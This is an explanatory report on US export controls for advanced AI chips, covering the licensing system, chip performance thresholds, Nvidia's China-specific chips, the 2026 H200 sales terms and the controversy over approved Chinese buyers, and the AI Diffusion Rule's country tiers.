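# US export controls on AI chips, software and models, and how they are enforced

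## How US export controls work and how they came to cover AI

US export controls on artificial intelligence are federal rules about who outside the United States may receive advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and some related software and know-how. Their main purpose is to keep China and other adversaries from using American technology to build weapons and the most capable AI models. The rules are part of a much older system for controlling "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and officials have mostly adapted that system's existing tools to AI.

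### The law and the agencies

The legal basis for US controls on dual-use goods is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code (2021). The act directs the President to control exports of these goods and gives the Secretary of Commerce the powers to carry out the controls. The Secretary keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign parties and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary can also require licenses, attach conditions to them, revoke them, and inspect, detain or seize goods.

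The controls had a less secure legal basis before 2018. Congress had let the previous statute lapse, so presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers for most of the 24 years from 1994, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). The 2018 act has no expiry date.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern dual-use goods. It also decides on license applications and brings civil cases against violators. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. According to Fergusson and colleagues, each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements can go through three interagency bodies and finally to the President.

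The Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. The Department of Homeland Security shares the criminal side of the work, and its customs officers can stop a crate at the port. (Weapons proper have their own licensing system at the State Department, and the Treasury runs sanctions.)

### What counts as an export

BIS (2016) defined an export in the EAR as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Goods that only pass through one country on the way to another count as exports to the final destination. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", unless that person is a permanent resident or has similar protection.

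US export controls still apply after an item has been delivered abroad. Moving the item from one foreign country to another is a re-export under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016). Changing its end use or end user within one foreign country is an in-country transfer under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016). If a data center in Malaysia buys American servers and then sells them to a company in Singapore, that is a re-export. Selling them to another firm in Malaysia is an in-country transfer, and so is putting them to a new use without moving them. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) states that an American-made item stays under the EAR however many times it changes hands.

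These controls did not cover renting computing power remotely. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in a foreign data center even if shipping those chips to the company would have required a license. A November 2026 rule extended the controls to some of this remote use, but not all of it.

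### One shipment, step by step

Suppose that a US company sells several hundred AI servers to a data center in Malaysia, and ships them from the United States.

The seller first classifies the item. Each item on the BIS control list has an export control classification number (ECCN), which is tied to the reasons for control. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Many everyday goods have no number of their own and fall into a residual category called EAR99. They can go to most places without a license.

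Whether an export needs a license also depends on its destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, the countries under US arms embargo, which include China. Advanced chips need a license for export to D:5 and to two other groups of concern, D:1 and D:4. Malaysia was not among the destinations requiring a license until the November 2026 rule added it by name, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason was the risk of diversion, the movement of lawfully exported chips to forbidden users, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So this sale needs a license. If the buyer had an American parent company, the seller could probably ship the servers without one, provided it reported the transaction.

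The seller may still be able to use a license exception, a standing permission in the EAR for transactions that meet set conditions, instead of applying for a license. If no exception fits, the seller applies to BIS, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy for that item and destination. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS almost always refuses. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) that some lawyers describe this policy as an effective ban. Under "case-by-case" review, approval is a real possibility.

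A license requirement can also depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign parties that may not receive specified US items without a license. For most of them, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. It applies even if the item could otherwise be shipped to the buyer's country without a license.

Advanced chips also need a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer operates. Exporting them to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore requires a license. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, after some confusion in the industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

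An end-use control requires a license because of how an item will be used, whatever its destination. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in D:5 countries or Macau. The sale would then need a license even if the destination alone did not require one. Morrison Foerster read the rule as also covering later changes of use, such as the Malaysian operator taking on a large Chinese customer two years after the sale, even for someone who was not party to that sale.

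Most of these checks depend on what the seller knows and what the buyer has told it, so a false address or a hidden owner can get a shipment through several of them at once.

If a factory in Taiwan assembles the servers with chips also made in Taiwan and ships them directly to Malaysia, American law can still apply to them in two separate ways.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to US export controls if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. Controlled parts are those that would themselves need a license for the destination. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* (2025) sets the threshold at 25 percent for most countries and 10 percent for a few under the strictest embargoes. A $300,000 server with $60,000 of controlled American parts has 20 percent controlled content, so the rule would cover it if it were shipped to Iran but not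 to most other countries. For some goods, any American content is enough. The November 2026 rule extended that zero threshold to US-origin advanced computing items inside foreign products when there is knowledge of a forbidden data-center use.

Passing the de minimis test does not free the Taiwanese servers, because the foreign direct product rule works independently of value. It looks at how a product came to be made. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) contains a version specifically for advanced computing. A foreign-made chip or server of the controlled kind meets its production test in either of two cases:

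- it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, for instance certain chip-design know-how;
- it comes from a plant that is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or that has a "major component" of which this is true.

A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, no matter where it was built. One such machine on the production line is enough to bring a chip under the rule. Since the leading chip factories depend on American software and tools, an advanced AI chip from Taiwan would probably fall under the rule.

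In the 2024 text, the product also had to be destined for certain country groups, or for a company with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The reach is now worldwide, and Morrison Foerster highlights its survival in November 2026 as a major development. Worldwide reach makes the servers subject to the EAR, but it does not create a worldwide license requirement. The seller must still work through classification, destination, buyer and use to determine whether a license is needed.

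BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company, such as a Taiwanese chipmaker, but the stronger threat is probably a denial order, which cuts the company off from US exports. This would be very serious for a chipmaker that runs on American equipment, but much less so for a trading company that exists only to move one batch of servers.

### Two aims that pull against each other

The controls are meant to deny adversaries military capability and, in recent years, frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). They are also meant to have the rest of the world buy and build on American technology.

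The statute's statement of policy calls for both restricting goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and keeping US technological leadership, which it says requires American firms to be competitive in global markets. The act does not rank these goals, and it allows officials to use their powers only to further all of them.

Administrations of both parties have said they want to prevent misuse of American technology while making it available to legitimate buyers. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule was intended to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In the Trump administration's November 2026 announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence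 Technology*, BIS committed itself to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" and to keeping sensitive technology from misuse.

These aims conflict because the same chips serve both. Somebody can later resell or rent a partner country's servers to a Chinese firm, so wide sales make denial harder. Strict denial costs American firms revenue and gives foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. The Congressional Research Service observes in *U.S. Export Controls and China* that relatively open sales to China before 2018 earned money for US firms but also helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

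How much blocking exports hurts American sales depends on whether buyers can turn to other suppliers. The dispute over selling AI chips to China is much like an earlier one over trade with the Soviet bloc. Fergusson and colleagues quote a 1969 House hearing on that trade, which described officials as willing to block a sale where the American product was distinctly better than its rivals. Companies replied that this quality gap was what brought them the business, and that if they waited until competitors had closed it, they would have lost the market for good.

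There is some evidence for the companies' fear. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market would reach 50 percent in 2026. Some of this shift would presumably have happened without the controls. For older types of chip, where the shift to local suppliers has gone furthest, CSIS also points to government pressure on Chinese buyers and to better Chinese products.

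### From October 2022 to November 2026

Policy has moved back and forth between the two aims, though on the whole the controls have grown.

- October 2022: BIS released its first broad controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, together with controls on some chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the agency revised the chip controls. From 17 November 2023 the license requirement also followed a company's headquarters, not only the place of delivery.
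- January 2025: in the last days of the Biden administration came BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up worldwide licensing tiers for chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed AI models (the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model).
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The text stayed on the books, and for the next year and a half companies were unsure which parts still counted.
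- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau, among them the H200 from the US chip designer Nvidia.
- November 2026: an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, came into force on 19 November. It created the control on remote access, added the five countries and made it harder for chip factories to show that certain customers' designs fall outside the controls. It also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, although American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the administration had restricted foreign access to the AI developer Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

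BIS announced the November 2026 rule but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff, had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The announcement also refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Since autumn 2026, US officials have written "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Elsewhere the term usually means a system far beyond human ability, but here it refers to the same class of technology as before. The rule's remote-access control applies to chips and computers under the existing classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090.

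## Setting the chip limits and the terms for sales to China

BIS has to define "advanced AI chip" with numbers so that sellers can tell from a data sheet whether a chip falls under the controls. The main number is total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can calculate from a chip's published speed. Chip designers can therefore design to the limits, and Nvidia has repeatedly built chips for China that fall just under them. The government has repeatedly responded by changing the limits.

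### How BIS measures a chip

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. TPP takes the highest number of these operations a chip could do in a second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

(The formula in the regulations counts combined multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, because the industry treats each step as two operations. The result is the same.)

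The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

The headline figure in Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 is 3,958 trillion operations per second, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. The regulations use the rate without that shortcut, so data sheet figures can't always be compared directly with the limits.

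The same calculation gives these results for other chips, based on their makers' published specifications. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, makes the MI325X. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
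| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

TPP is a theoretical peak, and real programs run well below it. It is therefore a rough guide to what a chip is worth to an AI developer, but a laboratory can check it.

A limit on TPP alone would leave an obvious gap, because a buyer could get the same total from a larger number of smaller chips. Since November 2023 BIS has therefore also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. (Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area.) The 2023 thresholds for classification number 3A090 have two levels:

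- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 10, so it falls under 3A090.a even though its TPP is below 4,800. With the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimeters, its density would be 5 and it would fall under 3A090.b, where the 2023 rule let exporters make some sales after notifying BIS. A designer can stay below the density limit by using more silicon for the same performance, but the extra silicon is expensive.

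Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800. This exemption mostly matters for gaming. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### The H800 and the limit on chip-to-chip links

The first controls, in October 2022, applied to a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

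The second test covered link speed because slow links leave chips waiting for each other. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results. The A100 had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600, so it met both tests.

But a chip could be exported freely if it fell below either the processing or the link-speed threshold. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) describes both as designed specifically to comply. The H800 kept the H100's full 15,832 TPP, more than three times the processing threshold.

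Engineers found ways to work around the slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that let the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. By then, BIS's October 2023 rule had replaced the link test with the TPP and density thresholds above, which made it illegal to sell the A800 and H800 to China without a license.

### The H20 and the case for counting memory

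Nvidia responded to the 2023 thresholds with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 limit. The chip's area is 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 limit. The H20's TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's.

The 2023 thresholds did not count memory, though, and the H20 can read from its memory faster than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350.

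Memory speed matters a great deal for running a model, as opposed to training it. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. Those are also the most tokens per second each chip could produce for a single user, and most of the H100's extra processing power would go unused.

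This example makes the H20 look better than it is. A commercial service handles many users together and uses each reading of the weights for all of them, so its speed depends more on processing power. The H100 is also far better for training. Still, the H20 is much more useful than its TPP suggests, and has probably become more so as developers have moved to "reasoning" models, which generate a lot of text before they answer.

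The government closed this gap with a letter to Nvidia instead of a published rule. On 9 April 2025 officials told the company that it would need a license to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month, about a tenth of its revenue, and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. According to Alpha Spread, Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter.

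Officials reversed the policy within months and began issuing H20 licenses that July, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter. The company's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought H20 sales could bring in up to $5 billion the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. The issues did not recede, and sales under the new licenses came to only about $60 million.

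### The January 2026 terms

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but faster memory. BIS put the decision into a rule the next month.

Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), exporters still need a license, but a chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits, and the B200 is far over both. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,920, is just under the first limit, and BIS may well have set that limit with the chip in mind.

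The 2023 thresholds did not include memory bandwidth, which the bandwidth ceiling limits in a published rule. BIS's definition covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't get under the ceiling by moving memory to another part of the board.

An application that stays under the ceilings still has to meet a long set of conditions.

**American supply.** The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States for any of its advanced chips, not only the model it wants to sell. It must also certify that the Chinese orders won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

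Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use in the country. The limit is measured in units in BIS's introduction to the rule, but in total processing performance (TPP) in the binding text. For a single model, both methods give the same result. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers for use in the United States, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

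The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so all of an older model's past sales count, even after American customers have moved on to something newer. The cap is half of that total, so it would be zero for a chip made only for China, which would have no American sales. The cap should therefore prevent another H800 or H20, which is probably its most useful effect.

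Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test it to confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed are no higher than stated in the application. The laboratory may test a sample it chooses instead of every chip. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

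**Customers.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no company on the Entity List is involved or will get remote access. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. The application must also list any intended cloud customers that are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights trained on them to customers not listed in the application.

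Some of the conditions are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip, and Nvidia knows its own sales. It is much harder to check what a buyer in China does with the chips two years later. BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks fit, but the rule doesn't set up a program to inspect Chinese data centers.

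The rule also covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese firm is therefore more likely to get H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

### The 25 percent charge

The requirement to ship from the United States also lets the government charge an import tariff on these chips. Most of them are made in Taiwan, and the rule in effect forces them to pass through American customs on their way to China.

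Trump had said that the United States would take 25 percent of the H200 sales. Collecting that share as an export tax would have conflicted with the Constitution, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids charging a fee for a license application. An earlier arrangement, in which Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chips in China, had raised both problems.

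A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports on national security grounds. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses. In practice, the United States collects 25 percent of the value of H200s that pass through the country to China, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

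The charge is therefore an import duty in form. A challenger could still argue that it is in effect an export tax, because it is aimed at goods on their way out of the country. The companies best placed to bring that case want the licenses, so they have little reason to sue.

### Many licenses, few deliveries

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The figures come from licensing records covering December 2025 to May 2026. Such records are normally confidential, but Mast, the committee's chairman, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish them on 19 November 2026.

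The US approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to China, according to *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (Inquisitr, 2026). *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) puts Nvidia's part at 579,868 H200s, which leaves 300,000 chips for AMD. If AMD's chips were all MI325Xs, the approved chips would have about the same combined TPP as 976,000 H100s. Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.16 million H200s to American customers to export its full share under the volume cap.

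Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Reuters reported in May 2026 that there had been no deliveries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but "very few" had been made. Reuters later reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

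Nvidia's H200 shipments to customers in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to AiSeek. The company's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $1 billion.

Beijing is a large part of the explanation. In May 2026 the Chinese government had still not formally approved imports of the H200, MLex (2026) reported, although BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies. When the telecoms company ZTE joined the list of US-approved buyers in July, Ferreira (2026) noted in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* that Beijing would make the final decision. China has been trying to build its own chip industry, and large imports of a better American product would take customers away from it.

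Mills, relaying a New York Times investigation, writes that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia had reported by July. The number is close to the 579,868 H200s BIS had approved, so it may count chips licensed for sale rather than chips in a warehouse. Otherwise, a very large number of chips must have moved after July.

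Nvidia has given up on these sales, at least for now, telling Reuters that "we have since stopped shipping H200s to China". According to Mills's figures, China provided 9 percent of Nvidia's sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The company's November forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data center processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

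### Who got the licenses

The released records caused trouble for BIS mainly because they showed approvals for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The agency had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together, these make up about 31 percent of the approved chips.

Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, told Reuters that this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". McGuire spoke of chips "shipped" to these companies, but the 31 percent is a share of approvals. According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

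These approvals did not necessarily break the January 2026 rule. The rule excludes military users as BIS defines them and companies on BIS's Entity List. The Pentagon keeps its list under a separate law, and being on it doesn't by itself block an export license. In its defense, the Commerce Department said the rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants.

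The Trump administration approved a smaller buyer, New Matrix, to build H200s into AI computers. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of the New York Times investigation, report finding little sign that the company existed. It was 17 months old, with an address in a new industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, and its website listed no staff, job openings or company history.

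New Matrix's owners had links to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2024 for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive semiconductor companies. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the investigation, names the founder as Li Bin and describes a second approved buyer, Maginfra, whose office was also empty. Maginfra shared patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that Washington had blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. In all, about two dozen companies had received licenses.

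None of this proves that New Matrix or Maginfra passed chips to anyone, and the reporting gives no number of chips for New Matrix. An empty office might mean only that a new company hasn't started work. But these companies would assemble servers for others, so the eventual user could be several sales away, and an ownership search should have raised questions before approval. Under the January rule, the exporter must rule out listed companies, but a company can pass that test even if its founder was once connected to a listed one.

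There is also some evidence that BIS was in a hurry. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that this sometimes happened over other agencies' objections. The accounts are anonymous, but they fit the pattern of the approvals.

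Congress was still investigating in early December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and maintained that the company had followed the rules, although smuggled chips were reaching China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

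### Should the United States sell?

The simplest argument for selling chips to China is that the sales bring in money. Kress told investors in August 2025 that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy", as Fortune (2025) reported. Huang has argued that revenue from abroad pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead.

This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, after forecasting no data center processor sales in China. A company growing at that rate does not obviously need the Chinese market to fund its research. If factories can't keep up with demand, each chip sold to China is one that another customer doesn't get, so the sales may add little revenue. The supply conditions in the January rule are meant to ensure that American customers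 get their chips first. Defenders of the sales can fairly answer that the shortage won't last forever and that a lost customer may be hard to win back.

Huang's main argument is strategic. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia chips using the company's CUDA software, and switching to another chip means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Chinese developers have little reason to switch if they can buy Nvidia chips. If they can't, they will learn to use chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, which could later sell its chips and software together to other countries. Huang has warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

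Beijing has been protecting Huawei's market itself, which weakens this argument. The United States offered hundreds of thousands of H200s, and the Chinese government held most of them back. It is hard to keep a country dependent on foreign technology when its government opposes that dependence. Huang's side might reply that years of American restrictions convinced Beijing to do this, and that a steadier supplier would have met less resistance. That may be partly true, but China's policy of replacing foreign chips is older than the October 2022 controls.

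The case against selling starts from what the chips can do. Seven Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick in December 2025 that China wanted H200s for AI systems that included "military and cyber operations". The letter, which Senator Ron Wyden's office's *Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration’s Decision* (2025) describes, turned the administration's own words against it. The Justice Department had called such chips the "building blocks of AI superiority" and "integral to modern military applications". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also said that the United States should not sell powerful chips to China. (Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, just as Nvidia would profit from selling to them.)

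Nvidia replies that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The H200 is also no longer the best chip available, and Huang wants American companies to have "the best and the most and first", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. On this view, China gets a useful product but stays at least a generation behind.

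That lead is smaller than it sounds, because a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200. A Chinese developer with enough H200s could train the same model as an American developer with B200s, though it would need more electricity and more work to connect the chips. The proposed sales are therefore best measured by total computing power, and "limited volumes" understates them. The 50 percent cap would let China buy half as many H200s as all American customers combined.

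How much harm such sales would do depends on what Chinese companies would otherwise use. If each H200 only replaced a Huawei chip of similar power, China would gain little computing power and Huawei would lose a sale, which is roughly what Huang hopes for. But if Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, companies would use H200s alongside every domestic chip they could get, and nearly all of the imported computing power would add to China's total. As long as that shortage lasts, large sales would increase China's computing power more than they would hold back Huawei.

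## Deciding which countries and partners may buy freely

BIS also has to decide how freely buyers outside China may get advanced chips, because a Chinese company can end up using a server sold to a company in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Since January 2025, officials have tried sorting buyers by country, data center security, negotiated deal and ownership. They now use several of these methods at once.

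### Three tiers of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most systematic attempt to decide who may buy freely. BIS reasoned that any export of advanced chips raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when it goes to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country with good export controls. It also thought the world would not get the full benefits of AI unless trusted foreign buyers could get chips in large quantities. So the rule required a license for exports to every country, then eased the requirement depending on the destination, the quantity and the security measures the buyer accepted.

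Commentators described the result as three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners. Eight were outside the European Union: the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The rest were Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. Companies based in these places could buy chips for use there without a license. The bottom tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, for which BIS would almost always refuse a license. Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and the UAE.

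Each middle-tier country got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 (about 49,900 H100s, or 21,900 of the newer B200s). India got the same amount as Malta. A government could double its country's allocation by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer (about 1,700 H100s) didn't count toward the allocation.

Large data center operators could get around the country allocation by applying for approval in advance. BIS offered two kinds:

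- **Universal approval** was for companies with headquarters in the top tier. It let them build in most of the world, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
- **National approval** was open to companies from anywhere except the D:5 countries and Macau. It covered one country at a time, and each company could build up to about 5.1 billion TPP there by the end of 2027, or roughly 320,000 H100s.

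An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for approved operators did not count against the host country's allocation. In return, operators had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services.

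A single nationally approved company could have had more than six times as much computing power as its country's whole allocation, so the allocation limited a country's total computing power less than it appeared to. The rule would probably have pushed large buyers toward approved operators, whose security BIS could check.

### Objections and a slow end

The rule was unpopular with chip sellers and many of the countries that buy from them. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided". Microsoft president Brad Smith argued in February 2025 that middle-tier customers would worry about their supply and turn to China. Two European commissioners objected that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

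The European complaint was strong. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, so Germany could buy freely while Poland, a neighboring NATO ally, was limited to an allocation. Goods move between the two without customs checks, which would have made a separate Polish limit hard to enforce. The allocations also made planning difficult, because BIS presented them as a three-year roadmap and declined to give figures for later years, while a data center takes years to build and operates for much longer.

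The warning about China is harder to judge. The limits never took effect, so nobody can observe how many buyers would have switched. Huawei would have needed enough chips to supply them, and Chinese AI companies were already short of chips.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". But BIS took another 18 months to remove the text. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) noted in February that a BIS rule had reached the White House for review, and that the government had promised "a more streamlined framework" for sending American AI abroad in its official agenda.

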